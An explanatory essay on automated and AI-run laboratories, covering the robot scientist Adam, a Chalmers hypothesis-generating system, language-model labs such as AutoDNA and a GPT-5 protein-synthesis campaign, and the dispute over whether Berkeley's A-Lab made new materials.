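Adam's instruments measured the cloudiness of a yeast culture, which indicates how much the yeast has grown. They could not directly detect which enzyme a gene encodes, so the software deduced a second hypothesis, about growth, from each original one. If a gene encodes a particular enzyme, a strain without the gene should respond differently from normal yeast to certain chemicals connected with that enzyme's reaction. Adam grew both strains with and without each chemical and compared the responses. A chemical that helped both strains equally would provide no evidence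 about the missing gene.

The expected differences were often small. Yeast has duplicate genes with overlapping functions, so a strain that lacks one copy may grow almost normally. This may also be why people had not identified some of these genes earlier. Adam therefore repeated each test many times and arranged the samples so that their position on the plate would not distort the comparison. It could start about 1,000 experiments a day and make more than 200,000 observations, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*, and a typical experiment ran for four days. *The Automation of Science* (2009), which announced Adam's results, draws on 6.6 million growth measurements.

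Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. Researchers verified three of the 12 by hand with conventional experiments, including the one about YER152C, and found supporting evidence for six more in the literature. Only Adam's growth tests supported the remaining three. The published evidence makes the six conclusions more likely to be correct but less clearly new to science, because some of the relevant facts were already in print.

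Adam also reached at least one wrong conclusion. It predicted that the gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine, and tests with 11 chemicals seemed to confirm this. But YIL033C encodes part of a protein kinase, an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off. This kinase helps regulate metabolism, so losing the gene could produce the same pattern of growth. Adam's model of metabolism did not include kinases, so the software could not generate this explanation. Sparkes and colleagues add that the gene might do both jobs, and some evidence supports that.

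Adam demonstrated repeated rounds of experiments on a different problem, whose answer was already known. It had to work out which genes encode the enzymes that yeast uses to make aromatic amino acids. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* explains that the software chose experiments to minimise the total cost of identifying the genes.

The choice of experiments affects how many are needed and what they cost. In a simplified example, yeast makes an essential nutrient in eight steps, and a mutant cannot grow because one unknown step is broken. Adding the substance that normally appears after step four restores growth if the break is in the first four steps, but not if it comes later. Each test of this kind halves the remaining possibilities, so three are enough to find the broken step. Checking the steps in order would take about 4.4 tests on average and up to seven.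 Chemicals also differ in price, so software may do better to choose a cheap test that splits the possibilities unevenly than an expensive one that halves them.

People supplied yeast strains and consumables and maintained the equipment. They had also built the model of metabolism that determined what Adam could propose, and they checked Adam's conclusions with manual experiments and literature searches.

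*Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology* reports that Eve, Adam's successor, found new drug candidates against *Plasmodium vivax*, one of the parasites that cause malaria. The work on Eve involved repositioning, or finding new uses for existing drugs. A drug candidate must still be shown to be safe and effective in patients, so this result is much less conclusive than the identification of a gene. Researchers later used Eve's robotics in a new system for generating hypotheses about yeast.

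### Two thousand hypotheses about yeast

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, which the team, including King, built at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The system starts from a database of about 60,000 recorded relations between yeast genes, traits, chemicals and reactions. It uses inductive logic programming to search the database for rules that each describe many mutant strains, such as "strains that are sensitive to lithium". It found 735 distinct rules, or logic programs.

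The software then compared these rules with existing measurements of the amino acids inside thousands of mutant strains. Of the 735 rules, 390 picked out distinct sets of strains. A regression tested whether the strains that fit each rule tended to contain more or less of each amino acid, and every link it found became a candidate hypothesis, for a total of 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. One link was that strains sensitive to lithium contain less arginine, which suggested that extra arginine might protect yeast from lithium.

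That prediction goes well beyond the evidence. In the measurements, low arginine and lithium sensitivity occur together in mutants, but low arginine may not cause the sensitivity, since a mutation could cause both independently. In the experiment, lithium reduced the growth of normal yeast by about 85%, and extra arginine made little difference even though more of it accumulated inside the cells.

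Brunnsåker and colleagues tested hypotheses about the amino acids arginine, glutamate, glutamine, lysine and proline. The automated equipment grew yeast for 20 hours under a stress such as caffeine or acid, with and without the extra amino acid, and then a mass spectrometer measured the substances inside the cells. Each experiment also included a control, an amino acid for which the regression had found no link. The table lists the seven hypotheses from this first stage, followed by two later ones.

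| Supplement and stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arginine, caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate, spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate, formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine, acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine, concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine, lithium | Higher | Little change |
| Proline, lactic acid | Higher | Little change |
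| Aminoadipate, formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Proline, formic acid | Lower | No decrease |

Five of the first seven supplements changed the effect of the stress, but only two did so in the predicted direction. Guessing the direction at random would have done about as well, though seven experiments are too few to judge the method with confidence.

In all seven experiments, the control amino acid also had a statistically significant effect. With formic acid, the control, alanine, had a far larger effect than glutamate, the amino acid under test, and almost cancelled the acid's harm. Amino acids seem to affect stressed yeast quite often, whether or not a rule predicts it, so finding such an effect is weak evidence for the rule that suggested the experiment.

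The measurements remain useful even where the predictions failed. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that several of the interactions were previously unknown. The interaction between arginine and caffeine is probably the best supported. It was strong and went in the predicted direction, arginine accumulated in the cells as expected, and alanine had a smaller effect. In the experiment with glutamate and spermine, the yeast became more sensitive as predicted, but glutamate did not accumulate in the cells. Another substance that the yeast makes from glutamate may have caused the increased sensitivity.

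The result for aminoadipate came from another pass through the loop. A regression on the data from the formic acid experiment ranked the substances inside the cells by how well they predicted resistance. The system then tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked compound the laboratory had in stock, and found an interaction of +7% for each millimole per litre of aminoadipate. Brunnsåker and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration that aminoadipate gives yeast resistance to formic acid.

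Aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast. The 7% figure is the amount by which growth with both exceeds what one would expect if each did its usual damage independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments* misreports it as a 7% improvement in growth. If an acid cuts growth to 50% of normal and a supplement cuts it to 70%, the two together should leave 35%. If the yeast instead reaches 40%, that is a positive interaction of about 14%, even though the yeast grows less than it would with the acid alone.

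A positive interaction can also appear without protection. If formic acid has already stopped most growth, aminoadipate has little left to suppress, and growth under the combination looks better than expected. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that such saturation may have affected the result. They also report less aminoadipate inside the cells after supplementation, where the hypothesis had predicted more. The experiment therefore supports an interaction between the two substances more strongly than it supports the proposed reason for it.

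The system's hypothesis that proline makes yeast less resistant to formic acid, the last in the table, needed no new experiment. A search of the system's database found that proline had already served as a control in the aminoadipate experiment, and those results showed no loss of resistance. The system could therefore give the hypothesis a low priority and avoid a run. This was possible because the database stores failed hypotheses and control results in the same structured form as successes.

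Brunnsåker and colleagues state that people provided no intellectual input beyond setting the system's scope and limits. People also prepared stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates between machines, transferred files between unconnected computers, and reviewed every proposed experiment for safety. The hypotheses came from the logical rules and the regression, and a language model, GPT-4o, turned them into experimental plans.

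The aminoadipate experiment is the study's only case in which new results led to a revised hypothesis and another laboratory test. The review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) calls the evidence for this kind of loop "still often anecdotal", and that description fits here. One revision shows that the system can complete the cycle, but it would take many more to show that the revised hypotheses are better than the original ones.

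### Optima and general statements

A Bayesian optimiser solves a problem that people have already specified in detail. Flex-Cat could find the best of 16 ligands for making the branched aldehyde, but that result does little to help a chemist predict whether a seventeenth would be better. For that, the chemist needs to know how a ligand's structure affects the product.

Data from an optimisation campaign can help people find such statements. The Flex-Cat researchers analysed their 680 results and identified ligand features that went with a fixed or a switchable preference. Besides searching for the brightest recipe, PoLARIS ran experiments designed to show how the ingredients react as the nanoplatelets form. Search data alone can be misleading because an optimiser concentrates on conditions that score well or might do so. It may leave few results from the poor regions, so a trend that looks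 clear among good catalysts may not hold elsewhere.

Adam's conclusions about gene function apply more broadly than an optimum does. If YER152C encodes 2-aminoadipate transaminase, this should hold in experiments that Adam never ran, including tests on the purified protein. But a broader claim can also be wrong in more ways. Repeating a catalyst recipe directly tests its claimed yield, but repeating Adam's growth tests on YIL033C would probably have produced the same readings and the same mistaken conclusion, because the error was in the explanation. Correcting it took a different kind of evidence about what the gene does. *Autonomous catalysis research with human–AI–robot collaboration* argues that people must continue to validate hypotheses generated by machines, and the YIL033C case is a good reason to do so.

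Adam could form hypotheses, but only within limits that people had set. It could not have found a kinase that its model of metabolism was unable to represent, however many growth tests it ran.

The interactions found by the Chalmers system fall between an optimum and an explanation. "Arginine makes caffeine more toxic to yeast" is a general statement, but the evidence comes from one reference strain grown in one standard medium. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that arginine and caffeine both act on TORC1, a group of proteins that controls cell growth, because earlier publications report that caffeine inhibits TORC1 and that arginine is closely linked to its activity. Their own experiments measured growth and the substances inside the cells, so testing the explanation would require an experiment that measures or alters TORC1 itself.

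## What changes when a language model runs the experiments?

Adam and the Bayesian optimisers could consider only what people had built into their models or lists of settings. A language model starts with fewer such limits because its training text covers many substances and methods that nobody listed for it. It can suggest a new ingredient, write instructions for a robot and interpret an instrument's output file. It can also make mistakes that an ordinary optimiser would not, such as calling for a negative volume of water.

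### From a written request to a running machine

A language model produces text, so a laboratory needs software that turns some of that text into commands. A user states a goal, and the model writes a protocol. A program checks that the machines can carry out the protocol, the machines run it, and the model analyses the measurements, which it receives as files. An early example was Carnegie Mellon University's Coscientist, published in *Nature* in December 2023. According to *AutoLabs*, a paper on a later system, Coscientist's GPT-4 planner broke a synthesis into smaller tasks, looked up the hardware documentation and sent commands to liquid-handling robots and cloud laboratories (automated laboratories that customers use over the internet).

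The model also needs a description of each machine. AutoDNA, a laboratory for DNA experiments at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, divides what each machine can do into "atomic services", which each combine a description in ordinary language with a piece of code. For example, a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, has one service to set the temperature and another to start the run (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*). When the researchers asked for a simple test for a genetic sequence without providing these descriptions, the model wrote a general outline that no machine could run. When they provided the descriptions, it wrote working code for the robotic arms, pipettes, thermal cycler and light detector, and added a command to close the tubes during heating to prevent evaporation.

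Zhang and colleagues used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets language models call outside software. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* reports that their system ran three rounds of changes to an enzyme that copies DNA. The share of successful variants rose from about 60% to 70% over those rounds, and the best variant made 37% fewer sequencing errors than a commercial enzyme.

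A plausible protocol can still fail on real equipment, so Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested their system, ProtoPilot, with checks for each device and ratings by laboratory experts. The test covered 294 tasks drawn from 98 established protocols.

The last step in the loop is reading the results file. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that the company gave its model Claude Opus 5 the raw files from a contract laboratory's check of a compound's identity and purity. One file was in an undocumented format. The model worked out how the file stored its numbers and confirmed this by reproducing the instrument's totals for all 2,664 scans. It calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%.

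The model used the other file to pick out four peaks that probably came from hydrogen attached to nitrogen or oxygen. It suggested the standard test of adding heavy water, which should make such peaks shrink or vanish. It first concluded from the test data that all four had vanished, but then checked and found that only two had. This was one routine sample, and the laboratory already had the answer.

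### Instructions that load and experiments that run

AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, translates a chemist's request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robotic workstation. It shows that a good set of instructions can still be far from a finished experiment. Gihan Panapitiya and colleagues tested 20 arrangements of AI agents, ten times each, on five experiments. These ranged in difficulty from a calibration sample of naphthalene to a timed synthesis spread over several plates.

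The trade magazine R&D World reports that the final version of AutoLabs produced instructions that loaded every time for the first four experiments and usually for the fifth, but the robot could fully execute only two of the five. The magazine does not explain what stopped the other three, so the equipment may have contributed as much as the instructions.

AutoLabs has the model check the instructions before they reach the robot. Using a checklist, with items such as units, delays and transfers between plates, made the procedures more correct. Checking without a list was better at catching wrong amounts of chemicals, but it sometimes introduced unnecessary steps, such as adding extra water.

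Help from an expert systems engineer improved the results considerably, but the engineer missed some errors, including an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's clarifying questions, its instructions were less accurate than those it produced without help. Human review of a protocol therefore seems to help only when the reviewer knows the equipment.

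AutoLabs automatically translates a goal into a protocol. It does not use the results of one experiment to choose the next, and its developers are still working on having it generate hypotheses.

### Carrying out a known procedure

AutoDNA closes the loop. In one test, its agents improved a method of making DNA in which an enzyme adds one base at a time to a growing strand. They searched the literature, compared two wash buffers and kept the better one. They then added a surfactant and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other reagents, which brought the yield above 98%. When they tried to shorten the reaction, the yield fell, and they stopped.

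Nobody had given the agents a list of variables to adjust, whereas a campaign like Flex-Cat's starts with one. But their result only matched what people had already achieved by hand. The average yield was 97.7% per step on a test strand of eight bases. Losses compound, so at that yield about 83% of eight-base strands would be complete (0.977⁸ ≈ 0.83), but only about 10% of 100-base strands.

The longest demonstration used DNA to store data. AutoDNA encoded a message as a DNA sequence, made the strands, stored them, read them back and decoded the message. In the 2025 preprint, one cycle took 162.9 hours and 9,365 steps on 25 instruments, and people only refilled reagents during the run. The system recovered the message correctly from 78 strands. The team published a later version in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports 11,382 operations for a full cycle,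 so the published run was probably longer than the preprint's.

Coordinating thousands of operations on 25 instruments for nearly a week is a considerable engineering feat, but completing a known procedure is not a discovery. The preprint cites an automated demonstration of DNA storage from 2019, and the researchers knew the right answer because they had supplied the message. In another test, AutoDNA found a cancer-related mutation, KRAS G13D, in a DNA sample. Sözcü's *Yapay zekanın yönettiği laboratuvar ilk deneyinde kanser izini buldu* reports that clinical tests had already identified the mutation. Testing new equipment on known answers is sensible because a wrong result reveals a fault, but a right result adds little to what people already knew.

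### GPT-5 and the cost of a glowing protein

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a robotic cloud laboratory in Boston, chose to work on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. The mixture contains DNA that encodes the protein, lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria, including the machinery for building proteins), and many other ingredients such as salts, sugars and amino acids. Nobody knew the best mixture, which is hard to predict because the ingredients interact.

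*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, February 2026) describes how GPT-5 designed mixtures to make superfolder green fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible. The protein's green glow makes its yield easy to measure. The benchmark was $698 per gram, from a preprint that Olsen and colleagues in Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University released in August 2025.

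Each design filled a plate of 384 small wells with 78 mixtures, four copies of each, plus standards and controls. GPT-5 wrote the design as a data file, and software rejected the file if, for example, it called for an unavailable reagent or a volume outside the permitted range. Some designs failed this check, so the researchers requested twice as many as they needed. Ginkgo's staff had written the robots' protocols, so GPT-5 decided only what went into the wells. The robots mixed and incubated the reactions and measured their glow, and software returned the yields to GPT-5.

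The researchers numbered the six rounds from 0 to 5 and changed what GPT-5 had to work with as they went along.

| Round | What GPT-5 had | Plates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its training only | 146 | First measured yields |
| 1 | Results from round 0 | 32 | Cheaper mixtures, similar yields |
| 2 | More results, and new reagents it had suggested | 64 | Cheaper mixtures, higher yields |
| 3 | Also the internet, a computer, data-analysis software, the Olsen preprint and fuller records of each run | 48 | Beat the previous best for 384-well plates |
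| 4 | The same access, and more results | 62 | Cheaper mixtures, higher yields |
| 5 | The same access, and more results | 128 | Similar costs, higher yields |

Published totals differ because they count different things. The six rounds used 480 plates. Smith and colleagues report 29,527 distinct mixtures for those rounds, although their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. For the whole study, they report over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, which yielded almost 150,000 data points because there were several copies of each mixture. The work took six months. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives two months, which covers only rounds 3 to 5.

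When GPT-5 passed the previous best depends on the reaction container. The reactions need oxygen and generally yield far more protein in 2-millilitre tubes than in a 384-well plate. In plates, many mixtures beat the benchmark in round 3. The headline figure comes from tubes, which people filled by hand because Olsen and colleagues had used them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) puts the tube record at three rounds after GPT-5 gained access to papers and tools.

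The cheapest mixture in tubes cost $422 per gram, 40% below the benchmark, and yielded 3.04 grams per litre, compared with the benchmark's 2.39. In a 384-well plate it yielded 0.29 grams per litre, barely more than the Olsen mixture, whose yield Smith and colleagues read from a graph as about 0.25. Another mixture cost $430 per gram and yielded much more in plates, 0.72 grams per litre, though its replicates varied widely.

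Besides loading the machines, people chose the problem, the goal and the limits on each design, and prepared the lysate, the DNA and the stock solutions. In its round 0 notes, GPT-5 flagged large differences in yield between identical wells, with a standard deviation above 40% of the mean. Ginkgo's staff diluted some solutions and changed others that formed solid particles, which brought the typical figure down to 17%. GPT-5 also kept suggesting reagents that were not on its list. The staff asked it to rank them and bought those they could find, but most of the enzymes it suggested were not for sale.

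Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws that the software check missed. In one, GPT-5 tried to change a fixed amount of buffer to make room for other reagents, and the wells ended up with too much liquid. This is probably the plate that Scientific American describes, in which GPT-5 included so many reagents that the amount of water came out negative. In the other plate, a unit conversion mistake left only glucose and ribose in the wells, and they made no protein. The error rate was low largely because the task was narrow, since writing robot protocols would have given GPT-5 many more ways to go wrong.

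The study also gives some evidence about judging experiments before running them. In rounds 0 to 2, a language model with the persona of a senior scientist scored each design before the researchers chose which to run. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores. Costs also fell in rounds 3 and 4, when the researchers used no scores. Smith and colleagues draw no firm conclusion, but these results fit Silver and Sutton's warning about rating a proposal before anyone has tried it.

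### What came from reading and what came from measuring

GPT-5 made its clearest contribution from reading before it had the Olsen preprint. Nucleotide triphosphates, which the mixture uses to build RNA, were a large part of the cost. GPT-5 suggested replacing them with cheaper related compounds, including nucleotide monophosphates, a swap that Olsen and colleagues had found crucial to their own savings. GPT-5 had no such result to copy, so it must have drawn on older chemistry in its training data. The suggestion still had to be tested, as did Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's.

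The largest jump in performance came in round 3, and its cause is much harder to identify. GPT-5 gained access to the preprint, the internet, a computer and fuller data in the same round, and Ginkgo's staff had just switched to a different DNA design and improved the lysate. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, notes that these changes coincided and reports that Jewett told *Nature* the new recipe is "broadly similar" to his own. Jewett added that it was hard to know how much his laboratory's published work had helped.

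The recipes support his description. The cheapest new mixture contains only ingredients from the Olsen mixture, except for guanine, which replaces one of the monophosphates. Olsen and colleagues had already reported that this substitution was possible. The amounts differ more, with about a fifth as much of the other three monophosphates and 50% more ribose in the new mixture. Most of the ingredient list could therefore have come from reading, but the amounts depended on testing.

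The published figures also allow a rough breakdown of the saving:

| Per litre of mixture | Olsen mixture | Cheapest new mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Lysate and DNA | about $1,530 | about $1,200 |
| Other ingredients | about $140 | about $80 |
| Protein made | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Cost per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |

Most of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA. The new mixture is 25% lysate and has 5 nanomoles of DNA per litre, compared with 30% and 8.7 nanomoles in the Olsen mixture. Smith and colleagues list 25% and 5 nanomoles as the standard amounts for their reactions, and a machine dispensed the same volume of lysate into every well of a plate. So people, not GPT-5, seem to have set these amounts. If the Olsen mixture had kept its yield with only these two amounts reduced, it would have cost about $560 per gram, and that drop would be roughly half of the reported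 saving.

The Olsen mixture might not have kept its yield with smaller amounts of lysate and DNA, because the lysate contains the machinery that makes the protein. GPT-5's changes to the other ingredients may have made the smaller amounts workable. Running the Olsen mixture with Ginkgo's lysate and DNA would help test this, but the main comparison uses the yield Olsen and colleagues published.

Some of the study's findings could only have come from measurement. In round 4, the median yield was 0.057 grams per litre for mixtures with no extra HEPES, a cheap substance that keeps acidity steady, and 0.177 for those with a large extra dose. In round 5, 5 to 10 millimoles of phosphate per litre gave strong yields and more than 25 gave almost none. A chemist could have guessed from the literature that acidity matters, but not where the limits lie for this lysate in these plates.

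Other patterns are less certain. In round 5, mixtures with spermidine, a compound that may stabilise RNA, had almost twice the median yield of those without it. But GPT-5 did not add spermidine at random, so mixtures with it may have been better in other ways. Only three of the six best recipes include it, and the cheapest does not. Smith and colleagues describe such explanations as plausible but in need of further experiments.

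The comparison with earlier work is also uneven, because Olsen and colleagues tested 1,231 mixtures, according to Buntz, about one twenty-fourth as many as were tested in the six rounds. A Bayesian optimiser with the same reagents, lysate and number of plates might have found a mixture just as cheap. Without that test, the study shows that GPT-5 could direct a successful campaign, but not that a language model chose amounts better than older methods would have.

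The recipe worked only partly for other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures, though not the cheapest, on twelve more proteins. Six appeared on a gel, which separates proteins and makes them visible, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The cost figure applies only to the green protein, a limitation OpenAI lists. All the paper's authors were current or former employees of the two companies that paid for the work. The paper had still not been peer reviewed in June 2026, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026).

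### Designing molecules for other laboratories to test

Anthropic's protein work of August 2026 divided the labour differently. Its Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target protein. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested whether they bound. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, though a good binder is only an early step towards a drug.

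Claude chose where the proteins should attach to each target, ran specialist software that proposes proteins and predicts how they fit together, and revised the designs over several cycles. Anthropic's staff wrote an initial prompt of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments), approved requests for things like network access, and ordered the finished designs. They gave no scientific guidance once a session had started.

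| Model and set-up | Limits | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets together | 48 hours, 12,500 GPU-hours | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets together | 48 hours, 12,500 GPU-hours | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target per session | 24 hours and 2,500 GPU-hours per target | 35.1% |

The higher success rate of the separate sessions may come from extra computing as well as from a narrower focus. Separate sessions for 15 targets could use up to 37,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised processor), three times the limit for a joint session. The separate sessions also included two targets that the joint sessions did not.

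Anthropic compares these rates with the 10 to 15% it calls typical, which it calculated from a public database. That comparison is loose because some targets are much easier than others, and Claude's own rates ranged from 0% to 90% across targets. RBX1, a target in one of Adaptyv Bio's public competitions, allows a closer comparison. 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound to it, against 3.7% of the competitors' entries. Claude's top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the winning entry.

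Anthropic counts 1,320 designs and 354 binders, with at least one binder for 14 of 15 targets. Claude had to produce 30 designs per target, but the total is higher than 450 because it worked on most targets in more than one set-up. Maltose-binding protein, the one target without a confirmed binder, had 90 designs. Anthropic left a sixteenth target out of the results, a form of the protein GDF-8 that clumped together and stuck to other things during testing, because the data were inconclusive.

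The campaign was not a closed loop in the sense used here, because no laboratory result changed a later design. Claude made all its revisions on a computer before anyone had produced the proteins, so only the laboratory tests added new information about which designs would bind. Those tests showed that between 65% and 77% of the designs Claude submitted did not bind, even though it had screened its candidates for binding.

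The GPT-5 study had feedback from the laboratory but ended with a recipe close to a published one. The binder campaign produced proteins without such feedback, and Claude had to check that they were original. So a closed loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for making something unfamiliar, though feedback can improve the next attempt. Anthropic has released its experimental data, so other researchers could use the 966 designs without confirmed binding to learn what goes wrong, much as the Haverford team learned from failed reactions.

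## Did the A-Lab make new materials?

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Chemists soon objected that the software had misidentified many of the products and that none of them was new. In January 2026, *Nature* issued a correction that lowered the count to 36 out of 57 and changed "novel" to "inorganic" in the paper's title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues still have a good case that the A-Lab made most of its targets in some form, but they no longer claim that the products were new to science.

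### How the A-Lab worked

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals with properties calculated from quantum mechanics. The team looked for compounds missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of crystals that people have made and measured. They kept those calculated to be stable or very nearly so, meaning that no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition would have much lower energy. They also dropped any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a set of recipes extracted from more than 24,000 publications. Of the 432 candidates left, 146 should survive in air, and the team chose targets from this group that had easily obtained ingredients.

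A chemist makes such a compound by grinding simpler powders together and heating them until they react. The choice of starting powders, or precursors, often determines whether the target forms. The A-Lab generated up to five recipes for each target, using models trained on 33,343 published procedures. One recipe used the most common precursors for the elements involved, and the others used precursors for similar compounds, as a chemist reasoning by analogy would. Another model predicted the temperature to use.

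Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it with X-rays. People filled the supply bottles, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with hardware faults. Software then estimated what share of the product was the target material. If no initial recipe yielded more than 50%, an active-learning program called ARROWS3 used the results to propose new recipes until one did or no options remained.

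### How X-rays identify a crystal

Everything the A-Lab concluded about its products came from X-ray diffraction (XRD). The atoms in a crystal form a repeating pattern, so they lie in evenly spaced layers. When X-rays strike the layers at an angle θ, the waves that bounce off one layer travel 2d sin θ further than those from the layer above, where d is the distance between the two. If the extra distance is a whole number n of wavelengths λ, the waves arrive in step and reinforce each other. This is Bragg's law:

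nλ = 2d sin θ

A powder contains tiny crystals pointing in every direction, so some always lie at the correct angle for each set of layers. The instrument sweeps through the angles and records a series of peaks, which chemists plot against 2θ. The positions of the peaks give the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms the layers contain. X-rays scatter from electrons, so XRD easily distinguishes nickel (28 electrons) from magnesium (12), but barely distinguishes tin (50) from antimony (51).

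If the powder is a mixture, the patterns of its ingredients overlap. Chemists separate them by Rietveld refinement. They list the crystals that the sample might contain, and software calculates the pattern those crystals would produce together. The software then adjusts the amount of each crystal, the spacing of its atoms, the shapes of the peaks and other parameters until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The adjusted amounts give each crystal's share of the sample by weight.

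Refinement can test only the crystals on the list. If the list omits an impurity, some peaks remain unexplained and the other crystals get too large a share of the weight. A different list might match equally well, so a close match doesn't prove that the list is right. A single score for the match can also mislead. A missing peak may worsen the score no more than a slightly wrong peak shape does, even though the missing peak could rule out the whole model.

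The A-Lab automated this work. For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. The network then predicted which of them were in the sample. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning, did the refinement. The team simulated the target's pattern from its calculated structure, so an error in that structure would affect the interpretation of the sample's pattern.

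### How a known material can pass for a new one

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the paper on social media soon after it appeared. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then joined him in a fuller analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It examines 43 products one by one, and its main objection concerns disorder.

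A crystal containing two metals is ordered if each metal has its own positions in the repeating pattern, and disordered if the two share the same positions at random. In a disordered crystal, the proportions of the metals can often vary continuously, and chemists call the whole range a solid solution. Standard calculations need a definite atom at every position, so the Materials Project represents all its compounds as ordered. It can therefore list an ordered version of a material that chemists have known for decades in disordered form, and the ordered version will look like a material nobody has made.

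Mg3NiO4 is a clear example. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the crystal structure of table salt, and they form solid solutions in any proportion. The repeating unit is a cube with metal atoms at its corners and at the centres of its faces. The Materials Project predicts a structure with nickel at the corners and magnesium at the face centres. In the disordered material, each position has a one-in-four chance of holding nickel.

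These two arrangements should give different XRD patterns. The cube is 4.203 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For layers one cube apart and X-rays with the usual laboratory wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, Bragg's law gives

sin θ = 1.54 / (2 × 4.203) ≈ 0.183, so 2θ ≈ 21.1°.

However, another layer lies halfway between each pair, and the waves it reflects are half a wavelength out of step. In the disordered crystal, every layer has the same average composition, so the waves cancel and no peak appears at 21.1°. In the ordered crystal, layers in which half the metal atoms are nickel alternate with layers that contain no nickel. The layers with nickel scatter more strongly, so the waves only partly cancel and a peak appears.

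The measured pattern has no peak there. The width of the cube also suggests a solid solution. It is 4.214 ångströms in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and in a solid solution it changes roughly in proportion to the amount of nickel. A width of 4.203 therefore implies about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in Mg3NiO4. The sample had the right elements in the right ratio, but in an arrangement that chemists already knew.

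People had made this sample by regrinding and reheating one of the A-Lab's products. The A-Lab made other samples without such help, and some of those are harder to judge. In MgTi2NiO6, ordering would only slightly change the heights of peaks that the disordered compound also produces. Leeman and colleagues matched the A-Lab's pattern using a known disordered compound with the same composition, plus 2% nickel oxide. They do not rule out the ordered compound, but argue that nobody should claim a new material when a known one explains the data. For MgV4Cu3O14, the peak that would reveal ordering lies at 9.3°, and the A-Lab's measurements started at 10°. Five other products seem to be variants of Naples yellow, a family of lead and antimony pigments dating back to ancient Egypt.

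### The critics' conclusion and the first reply

Leeman and colleagues sorted the problems into four kinds and counted how many of the 36 products that the paper presented as more than half target material by weight had each kind. A product can have more than one problem.

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern matches the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The team analysed the data with a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
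| Nothing shows the ordering that would distinguish the target from a known disordered compound | 24 |
| The ICSD already contained the compound | 3 |

Only CaFe2P2O9 had none of the four problems. The product reported as Ba2ZrSnO6 had the first three. Its published fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues got a better fit by modeling the product as a mixture of two unreacted starting materials, a known barium tin oxide, and the known disordered form of the target, which made up 21% of the weight.

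Leeman and colleagues conclude that the A-Lab's work produced no new materials. They accept three of the 43 products, CaFe2P2O9, MnAgO2 and Y3In2Ga3O12, as the predicted compounds, but other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

That conclusion combines two different findings. For some products, such as Mg3NiO4, there is positive evidence that the material was already known. For others, the A-Lab's data cannot show whether the product was new or known. The predicted pattern of CaNi(PO3)4 is almost identical to that of a known compound with nickel in place of the calcium, so XRD alone cannot show whether any calcium entered the crystal. The critics also had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't present their own fits as definitive. Their analysis shows that the paper had not proved that the A-Lab made any new material, which is enough to defeat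 its central claim, but it is weaker evidence that every product was already known.

The A-Lab's leaders replied to Palgrave before the full critique came out. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Gerbrand Ceder posted additional data on LinkedIn in December 2023, which he said confirmed the syntheses. He conceded that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defence of the automation, since an early system can be useful without matching an expert. It doesn't support the claim that the materials were new, which depends on what was in the samples.

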